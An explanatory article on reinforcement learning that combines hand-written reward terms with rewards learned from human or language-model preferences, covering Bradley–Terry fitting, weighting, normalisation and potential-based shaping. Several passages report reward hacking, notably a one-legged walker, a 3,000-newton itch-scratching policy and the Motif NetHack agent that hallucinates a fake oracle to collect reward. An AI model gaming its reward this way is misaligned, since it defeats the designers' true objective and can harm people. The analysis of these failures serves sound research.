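# Combining hand-written reward terms with learned preferences in reinforcement learning

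## The two sources of reward and what each contributes

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward that measures how well it is doing. A designer can write a formula that computes the reward from measurements such as distances and speeds, or show people pairs of behaviours, ask which is better, and fit a formula to their answers. Many systems in robotics, games and language-model training now use both methods, and they combine them in quite different ways.

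The *agent* is the program that learns. At each time step $t$ it observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns states into actions. The *return* is the sum of rewards from time $t$ onwards, $\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. The *true objective* is what the designer wants. No one can write it down in full and the agent never observes it, so every reward is a stand-in for it.

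### The hand-written reward

A hand-written reward is a formula or program that a designer specifies, and in practice it is usually a weighted sum of terms. The Farama Foundation's *Pusher*, a simulated robot task, is a typical case. An arm with seven motorised joints has to push a small cylinder to a fixed goal, and its reward at each step is

$$r = -1.0\; d(\text{object}, \text{goal}) \;-\; 0.5\; d(\text{fingertip}, \text{object}) \;-\; 0.1\, \lVert a \rVert^2$$

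where $d$ is distance in metres and $a$ is the list of seven joint torques. With the cylinder 0.30 m from the goal, the fingertip 0.10 m from the cylinder, and torques whose squares add up to 0.5, the reward is −0.30 − 0.05 − 0.05 = −0.40.

The distance from cylinder to goal measures the task itself. An untrained arm moves aimlessly and can't change that distance until it happens to touch the cylinder, so the reward also includes the distance from fingertip to cylinder as a hint, which the arm can improve from the start. The torque penalty discourages violent movement, and it can be larger than its weight of 0.1 suggests. With all seven joints at their limit of 2, the squares add up to 28 and the penalty is 2.8 per step, the same as if the cylinder were 2.8 metres from its goal.

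Designers mostly find such weights by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight self-driving publications whose authors described how they had designed their rewards. All eight had defined a linear reward and then adjusted weights or terms by hand until the agent drove acceptably. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked eleven reinforcement learning practitioners to set the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags, so that the reward agreed with an expert's choices between pairs of clips. Five participants saw only the totals that their weights gave to each clip. They revised their weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on the results hit the landing pad in 20% of trials. The other six also saw a score for overall agreement with the expert.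 They made 44 revisions on average, and their agents hit the pad in 63% of trials. The groups were small and the averages are rough, but agents trained with the benchmark's default weights hit the pad in 100% of trials, so most participants had missed a good weighted sum of the same eight terms.

Language models now do some of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward code, trains a policy on it, and revises the code based on the result. These rewards typically outperform human-written ones on benchmarks, but most are still weighted sums, and later revisions mainly tune the coefficients.

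### Learning a reward from comparisons

A *preference label* records a judgment that one of two behaviours is better than the other, and a *preference reward* is a reward function that a program fits to such labels. (Language-model researchers call it a reward model, and so do many roboticists.) Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the procedure up to modern neural networks. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, then gave it the form that became the standard one in robotics:

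1. The agent explores with no task at all. It earns a bonus for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so that the first clips people see contain varied movement and not just twitching.
2. The program draws two short segments, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, from the agent's stored experience. A segment is a run of consecutive states and actions, about one second long when a person is judging.
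3. A person watches both and picks the better one, or calls a tie.
4. The program fits the reward model $\hat r$ to all the labels so far.
5. It recomputes the reward of every stored step with the new $\hat r$. This is relabelling.
6. The agent trains on $\hat r$, gathers new experience, and the loop goes back to drawing segments.

Fitting $\hat r$ requires some assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

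$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the first segment's total reward minus the second's. The chance of preferring a segment is thus a logistic function of the difference in totals, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. The program then adjusts $\hat r$ to minimise the cross-entropy between predictions and labels:

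$$L = -\sum_{(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)} \Big[ \mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \Big]$$

Here $\mu$ is (1, 0) if the person picked the first segment, (0, 1) for the second, and (½, ½) for a tie.

In one three-step clip, the pushing arm nudges the cylinder steadily towards the goal. In another of the same length, it bats the cylinder away and has to chase it. If the current reward model predicts rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the steady clip and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 for the clumsy one, the totals are 1.5 and 0.5. The difference of 1.0 gives a predicted chance of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73, that a person prefers the steady clip. If the person does prefer it, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. The slope of the loss is 0.73 − 1 = −0.27 with respect to the steady clip's total and +0.27 with respect to the clumsy clip's total. A gradient step therefore raises the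 predicted reward of all three steady moments and lowers that of all three clumsy ones, each by the same amount. If the six predictions could be adjusted independently and the step size were 0.5, each would move by 0.13, the gap would widen to 1.8, and the loss would drop to 0.15. The label doesn't identify which of the three moments made the steady clip better. The model has to learn this from many comparisons in which similar moments appear in the preferred or the rejected clip.

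If the person had picked the clumsy clip, the loss would have been 1.31 and the gradient nearly three times as large. Surprising labels move the model most, even when they are mistakes. Christiano and colleagues guard against this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. That replaces $P$ with $0.9P + 0.05$, which limits the loss on any single label to about 3. Muslimani and colleagues instead use a loss that flattens out when the model is confidently wrong. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, they fitted the weight on forward progress to 1,429 comparisons ranked by lap time. Cross-entropy gave a weight of 0.5, below even the default of 1.0, because the large gradients from a few pairs that the model couldn't fit cancelled those from the rest. The flatter loss gave a weight of 7.0, and cars trained with it lapped about seven seconds faster.

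Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so adding 5 to every step of two equally long segments changes nothing in either formula. They also leave the overall scale loosely determined, and Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, treat it as arbitrary. They rescale their reward model every 100,000 steps to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. They chose that standard deviation by experiment because training is very sensitive to it. Rescaling is harmless when the preference reward is the only reward, but it becomes a nuisance when that reward is added to a hand-written term measured in metres.

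Relabelling has a more mundane purpose. PEBBLE uses a learning algorithm that reuses old experience, which saves a lot of simulated time, but each stored step carries the reward that some earlier version of $\hat r$ gave it. Without relabelling the agent would learn from several inconsistent reward functions at once. With it, 1,400 labels were enough on three simulated locomotion tasks to match the same algorithm trained directly on the written reward. (The labels in that test came from a scripted teacher, a program that compares segments by their totals under a reward hidden from the learner.)

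### Preferences as a replacement for written rewards

Researchers had been training agents on ratings and rankings for years before 2017, mostly on much simpler problems. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the task's own reward from the agent and had contractors compare clips one to two seconds long, which took three to five seconds per comparison. On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human labels did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. The games were harder, but with 5,500 human labels the agent still learned substantially on most of them. It never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, while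 the score increased only once the car was passed.

They then tried behaviours that had no reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. In the announcement, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), they said they wanted to "remove the need for humans to write goal functions", because they thought simple proxies for complicated goals were dangerous.

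Ibarz and colleagues pursued the same aim on nine Atari games and described their learned reward as a replacement for the hand-coded one. They added demonstrations by an expert player, partly because they estimated that comparisons provide "only a few hundred bits per hour per human". Agents trained on both demonstrations and preferences outperformed agents that only imitated the expert in seven of the nine games. Agents trained on preferences alone made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where random exploration almost never produces anything worth comparing.

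Both papers found that people have to keep providing labels during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the beginning, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played endless identical rallies. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward climbed while the actual score collapsed. Agents can therefore exploit a learned reward too, but a person who is still labelling can mark the exploit down when it appears in the clips. This may partly explain a result from Muslimani and colleagues, who fitted reward models once to a fixed set of human ratings. On the simulated robot Hopper, they got returns of only about 1,000, compared with 2,540 from the written reward.

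These experiments also still relied heavily on written rewards. Researchers graded the agents using game scores and benchmark formulas, and Ibarz and colleagues also used game scores to generate the labels in most of their Atari runs.

### What each source is good for

A hand-written term provides a reward at every step from the start of training, with no labelling cost. By contrast, the fullest labelling schedule used by Ibarz and colleagues provided 6,800 labels over 50 million steps, or about one per 7,000 steps. In 2017, the labels for a single Atari run cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Learned preferences are weakest early in training, when the reward model is untrained and the agent's behaviour gives people little to choose between.

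A written reward is also easy to read. Anyone can look at the pushing arm's formula and see that no term measures how hard the fingertip strikes the cylinder. A neural network fitted to labels can't be read this way, but a reward learned from preferences can be if the preferences are used to set the weights of written terms. Muslimani and colleagues learned weights for driving terms from comparisons that favoured aggressive racing, and could see that the penalty on collisions had fallen to nearly zero and the weight on overtaking had risen from 0.5 to 2.7.

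Instruments can measure some quantities that a person watching a video cannot see. Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalties from their robot tasks for this reason. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters' judgments of whether a task had been completed correlated well with the benchmark score on table-top manipulation (0.78) but poorly on assistive robotics (0.36), where success depends on things like the force of a touch.

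Preferences capture what a designer can recognise but not write, such as a backflip or, in an example from *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022), the quality of a book summary. *SURF* adds that some tasks have no single correct reward because users want different things. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) trains robots by combining a "formal" reward for explicit task knowledge with a learned "residual" reward for the implicit preferences that the formal reward leaves out. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) draws a similar contrast in language-model training between human comparisons, which are grounded in what people intend but are expensive to scale, and automated signals, including fixed rules on accuracy and format, which scale easily but may align less well.

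Hand-written rewards typically fail because of what they omit. When Lee and colleagues trained a two-legged walker on its benchmark reward, the agent got the maximum score using only one leg. This is reward hacking, which means gaining reward in ways that do not serve the true objective. With 200 human comparisons, they produced an agent that walked on both legs. Reward hacking also occurs on newer benchmarks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined 67 trained policies on humanoid walking and crawling. Nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much. On a task of scratching a patient's itch, one high-scoring policy pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

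Preference labels are expensive and noisy, and estimates of the noise vary widely. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one method's average score across seven datasets was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), by contrast, 60% and 55% of the human labels on two robot-hand datasets contradicted the benchmark's reward. The paper treats this as noise, but random errors alone would not be expected to push disagreement above 50%, so the labelers were probably judging at least partly by something the benchmark's reward does not measure.

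The kind of error matters as well as the amount. A Bradley–Terry model assumes that people are unsure about close calls, but someone who errs at a fixed rate, on easy pairs as well as hard ones, produces labels that "no reward function can explain", according to *Residual Reward Models* (2025). *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that errors which depend on the content of the clips are harder to filter out than uniformly random ones, because they form patterns of their own. People also agree less about less tangible qualities. The ratings from the two raters of humanoid and robot-arm clips correlated at 0.83 on whether the task was done but at 0.54 on whether it looked natural, and naturalness is the kind of quality one would want preferences for.

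### Where the two can meet

A designer who has both sources can join them at several points in training:

- In the reward sum. The agent trains on the written reward plus $\lambda$ times the preference reward, and someone has to choose $\lambda$.
- In the labels. A program ranks segments by written terms, and the reward model learns from those rankings, alone or alongside human ones.
- In a correction. The written reward stays as it is, and a network learns only what to add so that the sum agrees with the labels.
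- In a probability distribution over rewards. The written formula and the labels both count as evidence about the true objective, and the learner keeps a range of candidate rewards instead of settling on one.
- In a gate. A written test decides whether the learned score counts at all, as when a language model's answer earns reward-model points only if a program finds the answer correct.

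## Adding a preference reward to a hand-written one

The simplest way to use both sources is to add them. At each step the agent receives

$$r_t = w_1\, r^{\text{hand}}_t + w_2\, \hat r_t$$

where $r^{\text{hand}}$ is the hand-written reward, $\hat r$ is the preference reward, and both weights are positive. Doubling both weights doubles every return and leaves the ranking of policies as it was, so only the ratio $\lambda = w_2/w_1$ affects which behaviour is best. Researchers use such sums for robots and games, and language-model developers use them when they add the score of a fixed rule to the score of a reward model. The sum takes one line of code. Choosing λ is harder, because the preference reward has no natural zero and no natural unit.

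### Why the weight has no fixed meaning

If people judge a segment by the total reward inside it, adding a constant $c$ to the preference reward at every step doesn't change which of two equally long segments they prefer. The comparisons therefore can't determine $c$, and its value in the fitted network depends on the starting weights and training. Most recent work assumes that people judge segments this way, according to Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*.

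The agent, however, receives $c$ at every step, so an episode of $T$ steps adds $c(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1})$ to its return. If all episodes have the same length, every policy gets the same extra return and their ranking doesn't change. If episodes can end early, the constant gives the agent an incentive to prolong them when $c$ is positive and to end them sooner when $c$ is negative.

Take a delivery robot whose written reward is +10 for reaching a door and −10 for hitting a wall. Either event ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 100 steps. Reaching the door takes 60 steps and hitting the wall takes 5. With no discounting, λ = 1 and a preference reward that contributes only its constant, the returns are:

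| Behaviour | c = +0.5 | c = 0 | c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the door | 40 | 10 | −20 |
| Wander until time runs out | 50 | 0 | −50 |
| Hit the wall | −7.5 | −10 | −12.5 |

The best policy wanders with the constant in the first column, reaches the door with the one in the second and hits the wall with the one in the third. All three constants fit the labels equally well.

The learned reward's unit is just as arbitrary. If a labeler sees the same two kinds of clip many times and prefers the first in a fraction $p$ of cases, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted chance equals $p$, which happens when the gap between the clips' total rewards is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The gap is 0.4 for 60% agreement, 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. For 100%, no finite gap minimizes the loss, so the gap keeps growing until training stops or a penalty on large rewards limits it.

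The size of the preference reward depends on how consistent the labels are, which may have little to do with how much the preference matters. People watching videos of a walking robot might agree 99% of the time about which gait swings the arms more neatly, but only 60% of the time about which one strains the motors more, because motor strain is hard to see in a video. The fitted reward gap would then be eleven times as large for arm swing as for motor strain, even if the strain would wreck the robot. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which contradictory labels on similar pairs pull the fitted values towards zero.

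Technical choices also change the unit of the learned reward. A gap of 2.2 spread evenly over a 25-step clip is 0.088 per step, and over a 50-step clip it is 0.044. If the designer assumes that 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues did, then 90% agreement produces a gap of 2.8 instead of 2.2. A λ that worked in one project is therefore a poor guide to what will work in the next.

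### Normalising, clipping and tuning

The usual first remedy is to normalise each reward by subtracting its mean over recent experience and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the pushing arm's written reward has a mean of −0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.40, and its preference reward has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. A brisk push earns −0.40 per step on the written reward and 2 on the preference reward. A gentle push earns −0.50 and 5. If the raw rewards are added with λ = 1, the gentle push gets 4.5 and the brisk push 1.6, and the written reward has little effect on the difference.

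After normalising, the brisk push has a written reward of +1.00 and a preference reward of −0.50, while the gentle push has +0.75 and +1.00. With λ = 1, the gentle push still wins, by 1.75 to 0.50. With λ = 0.1, the brisk push wins, by 0.95 to 0.85. The two tie at about λ = 0.17. The weight now has a rough meaning, because one standard deviation of preference reward counts as much as λ standard deviations of written reward.

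But the standard deviation depends on the agent's current behavior. Once nearly every push succeeds, the standard deviation of the written reward might fall to 0.10. The brisk push's lead of 0.10 is then worth a whole standard deviation instead of a quarter, and the tie moves to λ = 0.67. The trade-off has changed fourfold even though nobody changed λ. Freezing the mean and standard deviation stops the drift, but then the effect of λ depends on when they are frozen. Subtracting the mean doesn't solve the problem of the constant either. It makes every below-average step a penalty, so an agent that is doing badly can gain by ending the episode.

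Rare, large rewards can still dominate an update after normalisation. If one step in 500 earns 100 and the rest earn nothing, the standard deviation is about 4.5 and the normalised reward for that one step is about 22. Clipping normalised rewards to between −5 and 5 prevents this, but it also erases differences beyond those limits, so a scrape and a serious crash may both count as −5.

The remaining option is to tune λ by training with several values, often powers of ten, and comparing the policies. This requires a measure of success other than the summed reward, such as a success rate or the opinion of people who watch the results. Some systems vary the weights during training. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to pick a rule for reweighting the reward terms based on how the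 policy is doing on each one. Across six simulated robots, this got about 6.5% more reward than a standard algorithm trained on the plain sum. None of the terms was learned from preferences, though, so they did not have the arbitrary units described above.

### Preferences about how a robot moves

In robotics, the hand-written reward typically covers the task, while the preference reward covers how the robot does it. In *LAPP*, Jian, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot this way. They gave the language model GPT-4o mini an instruction, such as a preference for quick steps, and numerical recordings of speeds, body height and tilt, and which feet touched the ground during two stretches of movement. The model picked the better stretch. They fitted a network to these choices and added its output, the preference reward, to a reward written by expert roboticists.

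They used λ = 1 for every task except a backflip, where they used 50 to offset some very large hand-written terms. The higher value doesn't mean the preference mattered fifty times as much for that task.

Adding the preference reward changed how the robot walked. At a commanded speed of 1.5 metres per second, the hand-written reward alone produced 2.78 steps per second. Adding a preference for quick steps raised this to 4.54, and adding a preference for slow ones lowered it to 1.67. The difference was smaller with Eureka, a system in which a language model writes the reward code, which produced 3.06 steps per second when the aim was quick steps and 2.38 when it was slow ones.

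Preferences also improved plain task success. On three tasks for a pair of simulated hands, success rose from 92% to 99%, from 91% to 97% and from 96% to 99%. The backflip showed the largest difference. With the written reward alone, the robot rotated 49 degrees on average, and with the sum it completed the full turn. (Both versions got the same help: practice at jumping, random starts in mid-air, and a lighter body during training.)

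Some of this gain probably comes from guidance that changes as the robot improves. Jian and colleagues prompt the language model to adapt its criteria to the stage of training, so that standing up counts for more at first and details of the gait count later. When they fitted the preference reward to trajectories from the whole run instead of the latest ones, the backflip's rotation fell to about 40 degrees. *MAPL* (2026) also applies preference learning to robot locomotion, with several objectives.

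Adding a preference reward does not always help, even after normalisation. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 human comparisons of routes that a simulated off-road robot took around obstacles. They normalised both rewards and tried preference weights of λ = 0.1 and 0.2. The robot trained on the hand-written reward alone reached its goal without a collision in 67.5% of trials. With an added preference reward fitted only to people's choices, the figure was 66.7% at the lower weight and 65.0% at the higher one. Three annotators then compared routes without knowing which policy had produced them. They chose the routes of robots trained with this preference reward less often at the higher weight (23% of the time) than at the lower one (33%).

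When Nayak and colleagues penalised preference rewards that were large or that jumped from one step to the next, success rose to 75.0% and 81.7%, and the annotators' approval rose to 68% and 82%. Normalising cancels the overall scale, so the penalty probably helped by smoothing out spikes at individual steps. They point out that comparisons of whole clips do not determine the reward of each step. They also asked people to tick reasons for their choices, such as safe clearance or a smoother path. Training the reward model to predict these reasons raised success to 73.3% and 68.3%. They tested each method on only about 30 runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

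A designer who can't justify a single λ can train policies for several values and choose among them afterwards. Any policy that is best for a sum with positive weights is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does better on one reward without doing worse on the other. (If one did, its sum would be higher.) Changing λ therefore moves among Pareto-optimal trade-offs between the two rewards. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023) build on this idea in *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*. They train a policy that is optimal for a baseline reward written in advance, which narrows the range of behaviours worth asking about. Then they ask people to compare pairs of trajectories, and fit a reward estimator that generates Pareto-optimal policies with the behaviours people preferred. They used preferences from a user study to train a policy for social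 navigation, in which a robot moves among people.

### Motif: a language model's preferences in NetHack

The fullest study of such a sum is *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), which uses NetHack, a dungeon game with dozens of levels, hundreds of kinds of monster and a new map every time. The game's score is a hand-written reward that increases when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. *Motif* adds to this score a preference reward fitted to the judgments of Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had never played the game.

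They started with recordings of an existing agent at different stages of its training. On 10% to 20% of screens, NetHack shows a short message such as "You kill the newt!" Llama 2 read two of these messages at a time, wrote a brief analysis, and chose the one that suggested better play, or neither. The prompt included a hint to favour a high score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or taking the stairs down. They then trained a network on 500,000 such pairs to assign a value $\hat r(m)$ to each message $m$, using the Bradley–Terry formula with single messages in place of segments. Messages about opening doors, finding hidden passages and descending stairs ranked near the top, and those about kicking the player's kitten ranked near the bottom.

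Klissarov and colleagues normalised these values and then transformed them:

$$r_{\text{pref}}(m) = \begin{cases} \hat r(m) / N(m)^3 & \text{if } \hat r(m) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\epsilon$ is the median, so the lower half of the values give no reward. This removes noise from an imperfect labeler, but it also removes the penalty for kicking the kitten. $N(m)$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. If "The door opens" has a value of 1.5, it gives a reward of 1.5 the first time, 0.19 the second and 0.06 the third. However often the agent opens doors in an episode, the total never exceeds about 1.2 times the first reward.

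Dividing by the count was essential. Llama 2's preferences sensibly favoured finding armour and weapons, but the agent had no action for using them in this version of the game. Without the division, the agent got stuck in loops of seeking these items.

One experiment compared agents trained on the preference reward alone, on the game score alone, and on a weighted sum of the two. The agent trained only on preferences scored higher than the one trained only on the game score, and the agent trained on the sum scored higher than both. With the sum, the agent did best when both weights were about 0.1. Raising the weight on the game score further lowered the agent's results until they matched those of the agent trained on the game score alone. Since the game score was also the measure of performance, this suggests that the preference reward helped mainly by making the game easier to learn.

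The agents' behaviour supports this. The score-trained agent rushed downstairs, where the points are, and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The preference-trained agent fought more, gained experience and lived longer. The agent trained on both used those fighting skills to go deeper, but died somewhat sooner. The score-trained agent also killed its own pet in 99% of games, since doing so earns points, compared with 33% for the preference-trained agent.

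The other four tasks gave a reward of 50 only when the agent reached a particular place. For the second dungeon level, the preference reward sped up learning, but a standard bonus for novelty gave a better final result. For the third and fourth levels, agents trained on the game's reward alone, or with the novelty bonus, never succeeded. Motif made progress with the preference reward alone and more with the sum of the preference and game rewards. The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. Agents trained on the sum succeeded in about 30% of games.

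In the runs without the game's reward, Klissarov and colleagues let the episode continue after the agent reached its goal. The agent's rewards for messages were mostly positive, so if the episode had ended at the goal, the agent would have missed out on further reward by succeeding. This is another instance of the problem of the constant.

### Misalignment by composition

The agent was getting the reward for finding the oracle while almost never leaving the first level. It waited, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters, so the agent stood near a monster without fighting back, even under attack. If the agent survived long enough, the monster eventually took on the appearance of the oracle. The program gave the reward because its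 test for success used only what appeared on the screen next to the agent.

The agent trained on the game's reward alone never found this trick, and the agent trained on the preference reward alone played in a way people would broadly approve of. Klissarov and colleagues use the term *misalignment by composition* for cases like this, where an agent behaves unacceptably when it optimises two rewards together, even though each reward leads to acceptable behaviour on its own.

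The flaw was in the hand-written check, which tested for something that looked like the oracle rather than for the oracle itself. It had been harmless because agents trained on the hand-written reward alone were too weak to exploit it. With the preference reward added, the agent learned to survive for thousands of turns and kill the mold. The preference reward may also have led the agent toward the exploit, since messages offering the player a corpse to eat were among those it valued most. The weights then strongly favored the exploit. With a weight of 10 on the task reward and 0.1 on preferences, one sighting of the oracle was worth as much as 5,000 new messages valued at one standard deviation each. So a hand-written reward that has looked safe with a weak agent may stop being safe once a preference reward makes the agent more capable.

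Two further tests qualify the result. In a version of the task that did not count hallucinated oracles, the agent trained on the summed rewards still succeeded, though less often, so it could learn the intended journey. When the researchers reworded Llama 2's prompt without changing its meaning, the agent trained on the original task went down the dungeon and found the real oracle. The same rewording made no significant difference on the ordinary score task. A designer could hardly have predicted from the two prompts which one would lead to hallucination.

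### Preferences as a hint that fades

In the oracle task, preferences were meant to help the agent reach the goal without changing it. Researchers have long treated human feedback this way, and have looked for ways to limit its influence on the final policy.

*Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) compared eight ways of using a model of human feedback to help an agent learn from a written reward. The feedback came from people who had trained an earlier agent by pressing buttons for good and bad behaviour. The task was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Knox and Stone treated the written reward as flawless by definition and the feedback as rich but flawed. One of their methods was the weighted sum, with a weight that shrank by 2% after every episode, halving about every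 34 episodes.

The sum beat learning from the written reward alone, but the best method overall left the reward unchanged and added the feedback to the agent's estimate of each action's value only when choosing an action. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) then repeated the four most successful methods on a second task, balancing a pole on a cart. The sum made no significant difference on this task, even at its best weight. Methods that influenced only the choice of action again did best, and they worked over a wider range of weights. Both tasks were small and the learning algorithm was simple, but Knox and Stone's explanation is general: changing the reward also changes what the agent learns about the value of its actions, while influencing only its choices lets it learn accurate values from better experience.

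### Potential-based shaping

A designer can also add the hint to the reward permanently and still leave the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number that estimates how promising each state is. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the written reward plus

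$$F(s, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent thus earns something for moving to a more promising state and pays for moving back. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted extras add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\, \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential is added when the agent arrives at a state and subtracted when it leaves, so it cancels. If the potential of the final state is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The agent doesn't control its starting state, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change.

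For example, let γ be 0.9 and let the agent pass through states with potentials of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 before reaching a goal that ends the episode. The extra rewards are 0.25, 0.22 and −0.80. After discounting, they sum to 0.25 + 0.198 − 0.648 = −0.20, the negative of the first potential. The agent also gains nothing by going in circles, since moving from 0.2 to 0.5 and back gives 0.25 and then −0.32, which sum to −0.038 after discounting.

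If the designer added $\Phi$ itself to the reward instead, an agent could stop in the state worth 0.8 and collect that amount at every step, for a discounted total of 8. Reaching the goal gives a reward of only 1, so the agent would never finish. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that are not potential differences. They also prove that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

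The argument requires the shaping term to use the same γ as the return. In episodes of finite length, every final state must have a potential of zero, because otherwise the leftover term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ rewards the agent for ending in a high-potential state. If episodes never end, the potential must be bounded so that this term goes to zero. The argument still holds if the potential changes during training, so the potential can be learned while the agent trains.

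Under these conditions, the problem with λ largely disappears. Multiplying the potential by any λ, or adding a constant to it in every non-final state, shifts all returns equally, though either can still affect how quickly the agent learns. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that adding this extra reward leads to the same updates as leaving it out and using the potential to set the learner's initial value estimates, which experience then corrects.

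### Learning the potential from preferences

Writing a good potential takes expertise, so a preference reward is an obvious candidate for the potential. Of the eight methods that Knox and Stone tried in 2010, the one that built a potential from human feedback had the least effect. They suspected that their trainers' feedback mostly showed which action was better in a given state and gave little information about which states were better. Comparisons between pictures of states avoid that problem.

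Müller and Kudenko get such comparisons from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. The agent explores for a while, and then the program repeats a cycle:

1. It draws pairs of images from the agent's experience and asks the model which is closer to a goal described in words.
2. It fits a preference model $\hat r$ to the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. It converts this into a potential, $\Phi(s) = 0.9\,\sigma(\hat r(s))$, where σ is the logistic function. Final states have a potential of zero.
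4. It recomputes the shaping reward of all stored experience, and the agent trains on the written reward plus shaping.

The logistic function keeps the potential between 0 and 0.9. The hand-written reward for reaching the goal is 1, so the net reward on arrival is always positive, even after subtracting the potential the agent loses.

The tests used simulated robot arms that had to open doors, press buttons and operate kitchen appliances. The written reward was 1 for each step with the object in its goal position and 0 otherwise. With that reward alone, many runs never reached the goal. Using the preference reward for shaping improved on the written reward in all five main tasks. Adding the preference reward directly, as in an ordinary weighted sum, helped about as much on two of them, opening a window and opening a microwave, but interfered with learning on the other three. On the button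 task, shaping also beat a detailed hand-written reward with access to exact positions.

The vision-language models were small, and their accuracy ranged from 48% to 75%. Always choosing the same side would score 49.5%. On the four tabletop tasks, the model picked the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever the images were. On the two tasks with labels no better than chance, shaping still did slightly better than the written reward alone. Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with a scripted teacher and flipped a fixed share of its labels. Even with every label wrong, the agent eventually learned to open the door, although more slowly at first. Learning became clearly faster once label accuracy reached 60%.

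These results fit the theorem, which covers only which policy is best, not whether a training run of limited length will find it. A misleading potential can waste much of such a run. The main comparisons also used only five runs per method.

A potential can't change which policy is best, so it can't repair a written reward whose best policy is wrong. If Klissarov and colleagues had turned Llama 2's preferences into a potential, the agent would still have earned the full reward for a hallucinated oracle. The walker that got the maximum score on one leg would still have no lasting incentive to use the other. A preference for quick steps, which raised the robot's rate in *LAPP* from 2.78 to 4.54 steps per second, would cancel out of the return and give the robot no lasting incentive to step faster. Preferences that are meant to change the goal have to enter through a term that does not cancel.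 That term can be part of a weighted sum, which brings the difficulty of choosing λ, or it can be a residual model, which is fitted so that the total reward agrees with the labels.

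## Using hand-written terms to produce preference labels

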